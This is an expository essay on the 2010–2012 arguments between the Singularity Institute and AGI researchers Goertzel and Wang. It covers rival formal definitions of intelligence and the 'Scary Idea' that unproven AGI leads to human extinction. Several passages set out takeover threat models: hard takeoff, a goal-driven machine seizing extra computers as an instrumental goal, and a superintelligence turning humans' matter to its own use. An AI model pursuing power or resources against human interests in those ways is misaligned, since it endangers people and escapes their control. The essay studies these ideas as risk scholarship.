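# Rival conceptions of intelligence in the AGI risk disagreements of 2010 to 2012

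## Who disagreed, and over what, from 2010 to 2012

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad, roughly human-level or greater ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or only filters spam. In 2008 the organisers of AGI-08, the first conference on the subject, said the field aimed to create "intelligence as a whole" by any available path. Between 2010 and 2012 two of the field's researchers argued in public with a research non-profit over whether building AGI would be a catastrophe.

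The non-profit was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later changed its name to MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked there, as did Luke Muehlhauser, who joined in September 2011 and was executive director by the time he took up the argument. Its two opponents were building AGI systems. Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project that combines several learning and reasoning methods around a shared store of knowledge. Pei Wang, of Temple University, was developing NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which has to reason and act on limited evidence and in limited time.

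The Institute used "intelligence" to mean efficient optimization. Goertzel used it to mean achieving complex goals in complex environments, though he thought this definition incomplete. Wang used it to mean adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Some of their disagreement about danger follows from these definitions, but a good part of it was about forecasts on which people who share a definition can still differ.

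### A former Director of Research

Goertzel had been Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, the organisation he criticised. The Institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008), a newsletter to supporters, named him in that role and announced that the Institute was sponsoring OpenCog. The Institute's money paid for one full-time engineer and one part-time developer from January 2008, according to *The Open Cognition Project*, a page on OpenCog's wiki. Goertzel's company Novamente was the other founding sponsor. In the newsletter, the Institute wrote that the ethics of open-source AGI deserved serious analysis, but that OpenCog would meet the deeper issues in practice only later, because its early versions would fall far short of AGI. Goertzel defended a similar position against the Institute's supporters two years later.

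The partnership faded when Tyler Emerson handed the leadership of the Institute to Michael Vassar. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) recalled that the Institute decided OpenCog was no longer within its focus and that he gave up the title after a delay, having never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. He stayed on as an adviser, and the biography printed with Dambrot's (2011) interview, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, still lists him in that role. In a much later essay, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel placed his time as head of research in the "early aughts", but the newsletter and his 2010 account, both written closer to the events, agree on 2008. The argument went back to at least 2000, when, according to the later essay, Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's earlier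 company, Webmind, hoping to persuade its staff to stop building AGI or at least to think hard about making it safe.

Neither side had much money. The Institute spent around $500,000 a year, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011). Goertzel wrote on his blog on 10 October 2010 that $25 million over five years would pay for a team of 33, and he bet that the team would produce an "AGI toddler", a system with something like a small child's general abilities. He had prospective funding for only a handful of people.

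That post started the public dispute. Readers influenced by the Institute filled the comments with the charge that creating AGI without a proof of "Friendliness" amounted to killing everyone. (Friendly AI was the Institute's name for AI designed so that its goals reliably benefit humanity.) Goertzel answered on 29 October with the "Scary Idea" post. The Institute replied mostly in 2012, when Muehlhauser began the conversations listed in *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (Muehlhauser 2012). He corresponded with Goertzel from 13 January into May and with Wang from 7 to 20 April.

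### What all three accepted

Muehlhauser opened with common ground. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, started from six statements, which Muehlhauser reworded slightly before putting them to Wang. In substance they are:

1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology could prevent it.
2. Humans can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
3. Humanity is on a risky course, because its technologies are powerful, people are often stupid, and a voluntary halt to progress is unlikely.
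4. AGI will probably arrive this century.
5. AGI will transform the world. It is a potential existential risk, meaning that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity, and it could also turn out better than anything before it.
6. Good results from AGI will take careful effort.

Nobody in this dispute thought AGI impossible, remote or harmless. But in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Wang accepted the list of statements conditionally, "depending on what is meant by 'AGI'". He meant computer systems that follow roughly the same principles as the human mind, though their bodies, motives and experience need not be human-like. Muehlhauser meant systems that match or exceed humans at using resources efficiently to achieve goals in virtually all domains. A machine that outperformed people in virtually all domains by very unhuman methods would be AGI by Muehlhauser's definition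 but not by Wang's, so the fourth statement is a different prediction under each definition.

The rewording also matters a little, because Goertzel had agreed that AGI would transform the world "after a slow or hard takeoff", while the version Wang saw did not mention takeoff. In a hard takeoff, an AGI repeatedly improves itself and becomes enormously more intelligent, too fast for people to intervene.

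### Utilities and goals

Much of the argument uses terms from decision theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a machine cares about nothing except calculating digits of pi, an example of Nick Bostrom's that Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed, and that its utility is the number of digits, in millions, that it calculates this year. It can get on with the job and produce 100 for certain. Or it can first try to obtain a second computer. Say this works with probability 0.6 and leads to 200, and otherwise the lost time leaves it with 50. The two expected utilities are

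- calculate now: 1 × 100 = 100
- seek the computer first: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140

and the machine goes after the computer. It would do so at any chance of success above one in three.

The machine's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to calculate digits of pi. Its utility function doesn't mention computers, so acquiring the second one is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because it serves the final one. The extra computer would still be useful if the final goal were curing malaria or making paperclips. This is why the Institute was concerned about harm that a system does while pursuing a goal that sounds innocent. Muehlhauser used the distinction in both conversations. He agreed with Wang, for example, that an AGI would revise its instrumental goals with experience, but maintained that it would have reason to protect its final ones.

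### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that advancing toward AGI without a design for provably non-dangerous AGI is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had found no clear written argument for it, so he assembled one from what he had heard and read, and said he was quoting nobody in particular. In his reconstruction, a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to diverge quickly into something with little respect for them. Once AGI reaches a certain level, hard takeoffs are fairly likely, and people have little hope of stopping them. A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

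Goertzel thought the reasoning was sound if one grants the premises, but even that may concede too much. If "fairly likely" means 60 per cent and "highly likely" means 90 per cent, the chance of takeoff followed by disaster is 54 per cent. That would be an appalling risk, but it is well short of the near-certainty his critics asserted.

**Random minds.** In 2010 Goertzel called this premise reasonably plausible but was not convinced. He suggested that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness that works against crushing other sentient beings, though he was no surer of this than of its opposite. His suggestion depends on what intelligence is. If it is only skill at reaching goals, a random clever mind has no reason to care about people, but if empathy comes with it, most clever minds might. Readers on LessWrong, a forum close to the Institute, argued over the same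 point in *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a discussion of his post. One held that an intelligent machine would not give up an endless series of mutually beneficial dealings with humanity for a short-term gain. Others replied that trading with humans beats ignoring them, but that a superintelligence could do better still by turning humans' matter into more efficient partners.

By 2012 Goertzel had a different, stronger reply, which was that nobody proposes to build a random mind. This reply needs no theory of intelligence. He and others wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it carefully among people. The reply defeats the premise as an argument against OpenCog, because we can infer very little about the minds a particular team would try to make from the odds over all possible minds. It leaves open how close to the target such a team must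 come. *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft that appeared on LessWrong that March, started from this reply.

Goertzel answered the claim that human value is fragile by arguing that human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms and will go on changing alongside AGI, so they look fairly robust. This addresses the worry that values which start out roughly right will drift into something terrible. But "fragile" can also mean that people cannot write down what they value accurately enough in the first place. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) defended this second claim for the Institute in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, and Goertzel conceded a good deal of it. He called human value "nebulous and fuzzy" and doubted that anyone could reduce safety to a mathematically precise goal. He drew the opposite conclusion from the Institute, that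 an AGI should pick up values by living with people.

The premise is about humans, so its truth doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. The harm a mistake would do, however, depends on how intelligent systems behave. A small error in a goal becomes dangerous if the system pursues that goal to the extreme, and the parties disputed whether intelligent systems would do that.

On hard takeoff, Goertzel disagreed mainly about timing. He thought a hard takeoff was possible and would not put odds on it, but he considered it very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He accepted the general idea of an intelligence explosion, and in March 2012 he told Muehlhauser that he had written an article called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable". The timing matters in practice because he planned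 to build toddler-level systems, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and let humanity choose the next step, possibly a pause. That plan is sensible if there would be years of warning, but dangerous if a toddler-level system might itself take off. It seems to me that deciding which is true depends on engineering evidence much more than on definitions of intelligence.

**Unproven designs.** Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff from an apparently friendly but unproven AGI was to end badly. He said it would depend on features of the system that researchers had yet to identify by experimenting with early AGIs, and he doubted that a proof of safety was feasible. He insisted that showing something frightening could happen does not show that it is likely.

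Goertzel said he had often heard the retort that the risk was not zero and the stakes were enormous. In 2010, Anna Salamon, an Institute researcher, gave a guest lecture in a course he was teaching at Rutgers University, and he asked her why an AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. As he remembered it, she gave the argument from random minds, and when he answered it, she fell back on that retort. The retort is a respectable case for caution, but it doesn't support "almost sure". Goertzel added that delaying AGI would also harm people, including those whose diseases it might cure.

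This last premise depends more on a view of intelligence than the others do. To expect the worst from every unproven design, one has to assume that the machine after takeoff will relentlessly pursue some fixed final goal. Goertzel suspected in 2012 that no highly intelligent system in the real world could be driven strictly by explicit goals. Wang thought an intelligent system's goals would keep changing with its experience.

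### Where the exchanges ended

Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied on 11 March 2012 that the idea was a common view at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he ended up believing once he had formalized the arguments. The Institute's newest paper, which he had written with Salamon, made only the milder claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, which Goertzel found nearly obvious. In their last exchange, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), Goertzel judged that both sides were relying more on intuition than on reason, and he included his own confidence that a well-raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent.

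Wang disagreed with Muehlhauser and Salamon's recommendation to speed up research on safety and slow down research on what AGI systems can do. He replied that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that more research on all related topics would bring more safety. Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same about making the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier, but Wang did not address the comparison. His more basic objection was to the kind of machine the Institute had in mind, which he believed no one would ever build. Muehlhauser answered that his notion of AGI was broad enough to include Wang's as a special case. Wang rejected this, saying that most of the Institute's conclusions were about systems that did not meet his definition of intelligence. He wrote that without a correct idea of what AGI is, the Institute was very unlikely to find out how to make it safe.

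## The Singularity Institute's definition: intelligence as efficient optimization

In their 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence as an agent's skill at "efficient cross-domain optimization", judged by the agent's own preferences. Optimizing the world here means pushing it toward outcomes that the agent ranks highly. A cross-domain optimizer can do this in many kinds of situations, and an efficient one does it without using much time, computing power or material. Muehlhauser presented the definition as a stipulation, and its wording goes back to blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008.

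Yudkowsky thought his notion was close to one that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already expressed as an equation. Their equation is more exact than his version, so it makes it easier to see what this conception of intelligence involves and where it has problems.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one. They proposed that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

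To express this as a number, they had the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed repeatedly, and the agent earns a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's only built-in aim is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, so a new environment can bring a new goal.

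The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where:

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour (including any element of chance) a computer could in principle calculate, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
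- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit its program needs. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits about one in a million, so simple environments contribute most of the score.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, because giving infinitely many environments equal weight would not produce a finite, meaningful total. Legg and Hutter chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial can also produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it comes from the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter wanted agents that expect simple rules to do better on average.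 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is serious because changing the weights can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would beat it. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would do, but thought they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

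### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

An imaginary agent called AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score. AIXI extends an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

Solomonoff induction starts from every computable hypothesis about where some data come from. It gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the hypothesis's shortest program, so shorter programs get more weight. As data arrive, it shifts weight away from hypotheses that fit them badly, and it predicts by taking the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. After 01010101, the hypothesis "repeat 01 forever" has a large weight because its program is very short. A hypothesis on which the pattern breaks at the ninth digit fits equally well so far, but its program is longer because it must also contain the exception. Hutter proved that if the sequence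 follows any computable rule, the number of wrong predictions cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for it, so the errors eventually stop.

A predictor only watches, whereas AIXI also acts. At each step it

1. weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it accounts for the history so far,
2. considers every possible future course of actions, observations and rewards in each of them, and
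3. takes the action with the highest expected total of future reward.

AIXI is an expected-utility maximizer, with reward as its utility. No agent can get a higher Υ score, because AIXI weights environments the same way the score does. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI, so AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence that either AIXI or Υ captures intelligence.

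Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, and even if one could, working through all those futures would be infeasible. Wang rejected AIXI as a model of intelligence because it assumes unlimited resources. Since K can't be computed for every environment, an agent's Υ can't be calculated exactly either. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by running the agent in a large random sample of simulated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

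The agent that scores best on this average may not perform best on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents which start with a good deal of knowledge about our world would do better here than AIXI. AIXI would be an unsafe driver because it would begin without knowing what a road is, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. For a related reason, Goertzel wanted to give more weight to the environments a system is likely to encounter.

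### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measured it on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. A pattern that takes one instruction to produce on one machine may take a hundred on another.

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, with complexities of 2 and 5 on one reference machine. Their weights are then 1/4 and 1/32. Agent X earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, so its score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 = 0.228. Agent Y earns 0.5 in A and 1.0 in B, so its score is 0.156. Now suppose a second machine swaps the two complexities.

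| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A is simpler | Score if B is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

X is the more intelligent agent on the first machine and Y on the second, although neither agent has changed in any way.

Any reference machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity K of any object by at most the length of the translator. A translator of 100 bits hardly matters if the object is a file of several million bits. But K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a change of only three bits was enough for the example above, and 100 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by as much as 2^100.

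Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, and that nobody had found an elegant way to pick the right one. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure is biased without some constraint on the machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

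Leike and Hutter's central construction starts with any policy that a computer could follow, even a foolish one. The trap for that policy is an environment that behaves just like the usual mixture of all computable environments for as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They showed that a legitimate reference machine can be chosen so that AIXI starts out giving this trap any weight short of certainty, such as 99 per cent.

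While AIXI follows the policy, it gets no evidence about whether the trap is real, since the trap and the usual mixture produce the same observations. It could only find out by departing from the policy. AIXI assigns a 99 per cent probability to getting no reward if it departs, and the reward is at most 1 otherwise, so the expected reward from departing is at most about 0.01. If the policy's expected reward is higher, AIXI keeps following it and never learns that the trap wasn't there. Leike and Hutter called the resulting set of starting weights a dogmatic prior.

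A bad reference machine does only limited harm to Solomonoff induction but can ruin AIXI. Solomonoff induction receives the next digit whatever it predicted, so it can correct its weights after a mistake, but AIXI's actions determine what it observes. In a digit-prediction task, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only one digit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

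An AIXI that uses one reference machine can have an intelligence score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

I think that conclusion is stronger than the practical worry, but the obvious way to avoid it does not work very well. Leike and Hutter agreed that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and nobody designing a fair test would pick one with a trap inside it, but there is no accepted account of what makes a machine natural. One could require a short translator to and from a machine that everybody trusts, but somebody would have to choose that machine. Even a dogmatic machine can meet this requirement, since the one in the 99 per cent example can imitate the ordinary machine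 with only seven extra bits. So Deep Blue probably does rank below a flexible learner, since that holds on any machine people are likely to use, but AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine that the theory does not make.

### Optimization power

In *Optimization*, posted on 13 September, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring the power of a mind by how improbable its achievements would be if they came about at random. This approach requires neither a reference machine nor a stream of rewards. Legg commented on the post. In October, Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

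The calculation ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, then finds the fraction that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved. If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent achieves its fourth favourite, a random choice would have done at least as well with a probability of 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2^8, the agent has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Achieving its favourite would have taken 10 bits, because each additional bit halves the fraction.

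The measure depends heavily on how we rank the outcomes. If the agent reached its fourth choice but we had its preferences upside down, we would count 1,021 outcomes as at least equally good and credit it with only about 0.004 bits. It is also easy to find optimization where there is none. If a coin is tossed 30 times, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up and exerted 30 bits of optimization to get it. Yudkowsky answered that we should talk about a mind's wants only when doing so shortens our description of events. Describing the wish for that sequence takes 30 bits, as many as describing the sequence itself, so the description is no shorter. But "it is trying to win" is a short description of a chess program that helps predict the outcomes of many games.

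The number also depends on what would have happened without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review that starts from Yudkowsky's proposal, includes a default distribution, which can represent what we expect if the agent does nothing. If the four best outcomes had a combined 50% chance of happening anyway, reaching one of them would count as 1 bit instead of 8. Someone has to choose this baseline, just as someone has to choose Legg and Hutter's reference machine, but the baseline is less abstract because we can often find out what would have happened by default in a particular problem. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could calculate exact optimization power for the great majority of real problems. He saw it as an ideal for comparing practical methods, much as people use exact probability theory.

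One reader doubted that bits measure even roughly how difficult a task is. The reader compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but the song is obviously the harder task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person immediately sees how to write a short program for it, and that it really would be harder for a blind search. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of results, but it also implies that bits alone don't measure how cleverly a system got its result, which is what people usually want to know when they ask about intelligence.

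### Dividing by resources

Natural selection raises the same difficulty. It produced bees, beavers and people, so its optimization power is immense, but Yudkowsky did not want to call it more intelligent than a human engineer. Natural selection took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, about 10^44 experiments. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a post of 29 October 2008, he argued that human engineers with as much time and as many trials would produce something overwhelmingly better. He therefore defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used.

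Robin Hanson, an economist who was debating the future of AI with Yudkowsky, objected that simply dividing output by input makes little sense. Economists use a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to each of its inputs, and doubling the inputs need not double the output. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits out of a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits out of two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

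Arithmetic supports him. A random search needs on average 2^40 attempts, about a trillion, to hit a 40-bit target, and 2^80, about a trillion times as many, to hit an 80-bit target. A search that gets double the bits for double the effort therefore scales far better than random search, but dividing bits by effort hides this because the ratio stays the same.

Yudkowsky called his division of optimization power by resources "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This seems the most defensible form of the definition. It cannot rank two systems if one does better with few resources and the other does better with many. It also provides no scale, so when the Institute spoke of a machine far more intelligent than people,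 it could not measure the difference. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, kept the formula while admitting that it was imprecise.

### What the Institute added to Legg and Hutter

Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition counts resource use against an agent because two agents can have the same optimization power while one seems to optimize more intelligently. Legg and Hutter had considered doing this and rejected it. They argued that the definition needn't mention resource limits if they are unavoidable, and that if a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Under the Institute's definition, the rat would be more intelligent, at least if brain size is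 the resource we count.

I think the rat is a good objection to defining the everyday word "intelligence" as the quotient. The objection matters less to the argument about risk, which concerns what a machine could bring about with the resources it is likely to have. Optimization power itself is more relevant there, and Yudkowsky recommended it for talking about raw impact.

The Institute's definition also judges an agent by its own preferences. The machine from the previous section, which cares only about calculating digits of pi, may ignore the coins and score badly in one of Legg and Hutter's environments where reward comes from guessing coin tosses. Under the Institute's definition, its intelligence depends on how well it gets digits of pi calculated, which it may do superbly. Legg and Hutter admitted that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the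 state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They put reward in the environment for simplicity, and because an agent with complete control over its own reward could award itself the maximum.

This change makes the definition much better suited to the Institute's worry, because a machine can now count as highly intelligent when judged by goals that nobody else shares. The definition can't settle whether such machines are likely.

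### Why the definition appealed

In the post on economics, Yudkowsky argued that IQ tests could not define intelligence because they are built around people. He compared using one for machines to designing the first aeroplane with a test of "flight quality" standardised on the average pigeon. He also rejected measuring how much utility a system achieves. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five does not change its preferences, so comparing the raw numbers of two agents with different utility functions is meaningless. Optimization power avoids this problem by counting places in a ranking.

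Yudkowsky also wanted the definition to allow shortcuts. A chess rating measures how well a player does within the rules. In real life nothing stops a player from taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand, and he wanted to count that as creative. The Institute's definition depends only on the state the world ends up in and places no limit on how the agent gets it there, which is close to what the Institute feared about AGI. If a machine can reach whatever it prefers by almost any route, it follows fairly directly that the machine is dangerous when its preferences are bad. The rest of the argument depends on the claims that people will build such a machine and that they will get its preferences wrong.

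Legg and Hutter said explicitly that it did not matter whether a machine looked intelligent on the inside. They accepted that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would be intelligent if it performed well enough. Leike and Hutter later proved that a table can score as close to AIXI as one likes if it stores AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period, whatever it does afterwards. The Institute's definition penalizes resource use, which would count heavily against such a table, so a machine's design matters under that definition only to the extent that a bad design wastes resources.

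Leaving design out of the definition suited an organisation that wanted to reach conclusions about AGI in general, whoever built it. But calculating optimization power requires a single ranking of outcomes, which a system whose preferences change as it learns doesn't have. Yudkowsky cautioned in 2008 that we can't always start by assuming that a system has a fixed utility function, or any utility function at all. Muehlhauser and Salamon refer to "the agent's preferences" without saying how stable they are, so reading their definition as describing a machine with one fixed final goal adds an assumption.

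Yudkowsky's earlier paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" described cognitive architecture, the parts of a mind and how they work together. Such a theory is compatible with defining intelligence by its results. By 2008 he wanted the definition to separate function from form, and he faulted the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, for mixing the two. He compared the test to saying that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane.

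## Goertzel and OpenCog: intelligence as an architecture suited to its world

Goertzel also defined intelligence by its results, and had done so for years before he argued with the Institute. Legg and Hutter included his phrase "achieving complex goals in complex environments" in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), along with their own definition. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel explained that on this view a system's goal can be anything, provided it is complex and the system achieves it. He added that he was using the view to guide his own work on AGI. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) compared his definition with Legg and Hutter's and found that the two agree in their fundamentals.

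Goertzel also worked with a goal-based definition of intelligence, but unlike the Institute, he concluded from it that a mind with limited resources must have a design that suits the world it lives in. So the dispute was not simply between people who saw intelligence as optimization and people who didn't.

### Pragmatic general intelligence

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a measure that was closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which is partly universal and partly specialised for particular environments and goals. He had outlined the approach a year earlier. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, hoped to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and excessive anthropomorphism. He called the new measure pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel (2021), in *The General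 Theory of General Intelligence*, restated it in a formula that comes to this:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Goertzel described his formula for intelligence as a slight generalization of Legg and Hutter's, which was Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ). His sum runs over environments μ, goals g and stretches of time T.

| | Legg and Hutter | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an environment | 2^(−K(μ)), which depends on its shortest program | ν(μ), any distribution one chooses to assume |
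| Goals | Part of the environment, which gives out the reward | A separate function g, with its own weight γ(g, μ) in each environment |
| Time | The agent's whole future | Only stretches of time that suit the goal, for which τ is 1 and not 0 |
| Performance V | Expected total reward | Expected reward for goal g during T |

A goal here is a rule that assigns a reward to the history so far. The goal "make tea" might have a large weight in a kitchen and none on the seabed, and it makes sense to judge the attempt over five minutes but not five milliseconds. Goertzel limited his definition to cases where the sum converges.

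The change in weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are two environments with one goal in each. One is a number game that takes 3 bits to describe, and the other is a kitchen that takes 10 (a real one would take vastly more). A household robot scores 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.1 in the game, while a puzzle solver scores 0.05 in the kitchen and 0.9 in the game. With Legg and Hutter's weights, the robot's total is about 0.013 and the puzzle solver's is about 0.113. If the machine will face the kitchen nine times out of ten, Goertzel's weights are 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.1 for the game, so the robot's total is 0.73 and the puzzle solver's is 0.135.

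This addresses the complaint that universal intelligence rewards success in worlds nobody inhabits, but someone still has to choose the weights. Goertzel and Monroe (2017), in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, admitted that the result always depends on who defines the measure of complexity. They suggested that much of intelligence may lie in finding the right language for describing reality and the right way to measure complexity, after which optimizing is "mathematical crunching". If so, a formula that takes the complexity measure as given leaves out much of intelligence.

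Goertzel's formal agent also receives its goals as an input, along with its observations and rewards. The machine that pursues only digits of pi would therefore score as badly on his measure as on Legg and Hutter's if it ignored the goals people gave it. The Institute feared this kind of machine, so Goertzel's measure is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is, even if it is a better guide to how useful it will be.

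### Charging for resources

Goertzel's second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides performance by the resources the agent uses. If an agent always spends Q units of resources on a goal, its expected reward V for that goal counts as V/Q. If the amount varies, the formula averages 1/Q over the possible amounts.

The division has much the same problem as Yudkowsky's. Suppose one system earns 0.9 with 10 units of computing and another earns 0.1 with one unit. Their scores are 0.09 and 0.1, so the system that nearly always fails scores higher because it uses less computing. In his 2021 review, Goertzel mentioned the alternative of treating low resource use as a separate objective and looking for systems that no rival beats on one objective without doing worse on another. This is more sensible, but it leaves these two systems unranked, as Yudkowsky's partial ordering would.

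He also proposed a measure of breadth, to separate general AI from narrow AI. It is the entropy of the shares of an agent's total success that come from each context in which it does well, and it is larger the more evenly that success is spread. A program that succeeds only at chess has an entropy of 0, and one that succeeds equally in eight contexts has an entropy of 3 bits. An agent that is equally feeble at everything counts as very broad, so breadth can only supplement the other measures.

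### Why the world should shape the design

The formulas don't describe how a mind works inside. Goertzel moved from them to a design by taking into account that any real system has finite resources and will therefore be better at some things than at others. Goertzel and Monroe pointed out that people, for example, are much cleverer in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen.

Goertzel thought that human intelligence evolved largely because people needed to deal with one another in a shared environment that they could perceive and act on. Living this way requires several kinds of memory, including memory for facts, events, skills, and sights and movements. He inferred that a machine with limited resources, if it is to live among people, should have these kinds of memory too, with a way of learning suited to each. His general idea, which he called the Mind-World Correspondence Principle,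 was that a system with limited resources can be generally intelligent in a complex environment only if its internal dynamics show many of the same high-level patterns as the environment. His example was hierarchy, which is common both in our part of the universe and in the brain.

This argument plausibly explains why brains aren't blank all-purpose learners, but it can't tell an engineer what to build because it doesn't specify which patterns a mind must share with its world. Goertzel and Monroe accepted that many designs could work, though they expected all of them to develop some similar structures. The argument also depends on the machine's environment. In 2011, Goertzel told Dambrot that the internet, with its billions of documents and millions of webcams, is so unlike ordinary human surroundings that one might question whether a human-like architecture suits it.

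### How OpenCog was meant to work

The Atomspace, OpenCog's shared store of knowledge, is a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two items at once. It can contain facts, procedures, memories of events and the system's own goals, all in one format. Several processes work on it:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws uncertain conclusions. Each statement has a strength, which is a probability, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence there is for it.
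- A program learner searches for small programs that achieve something. It prefers short ones, a bias that Goertzel took from Solomonoff induction.
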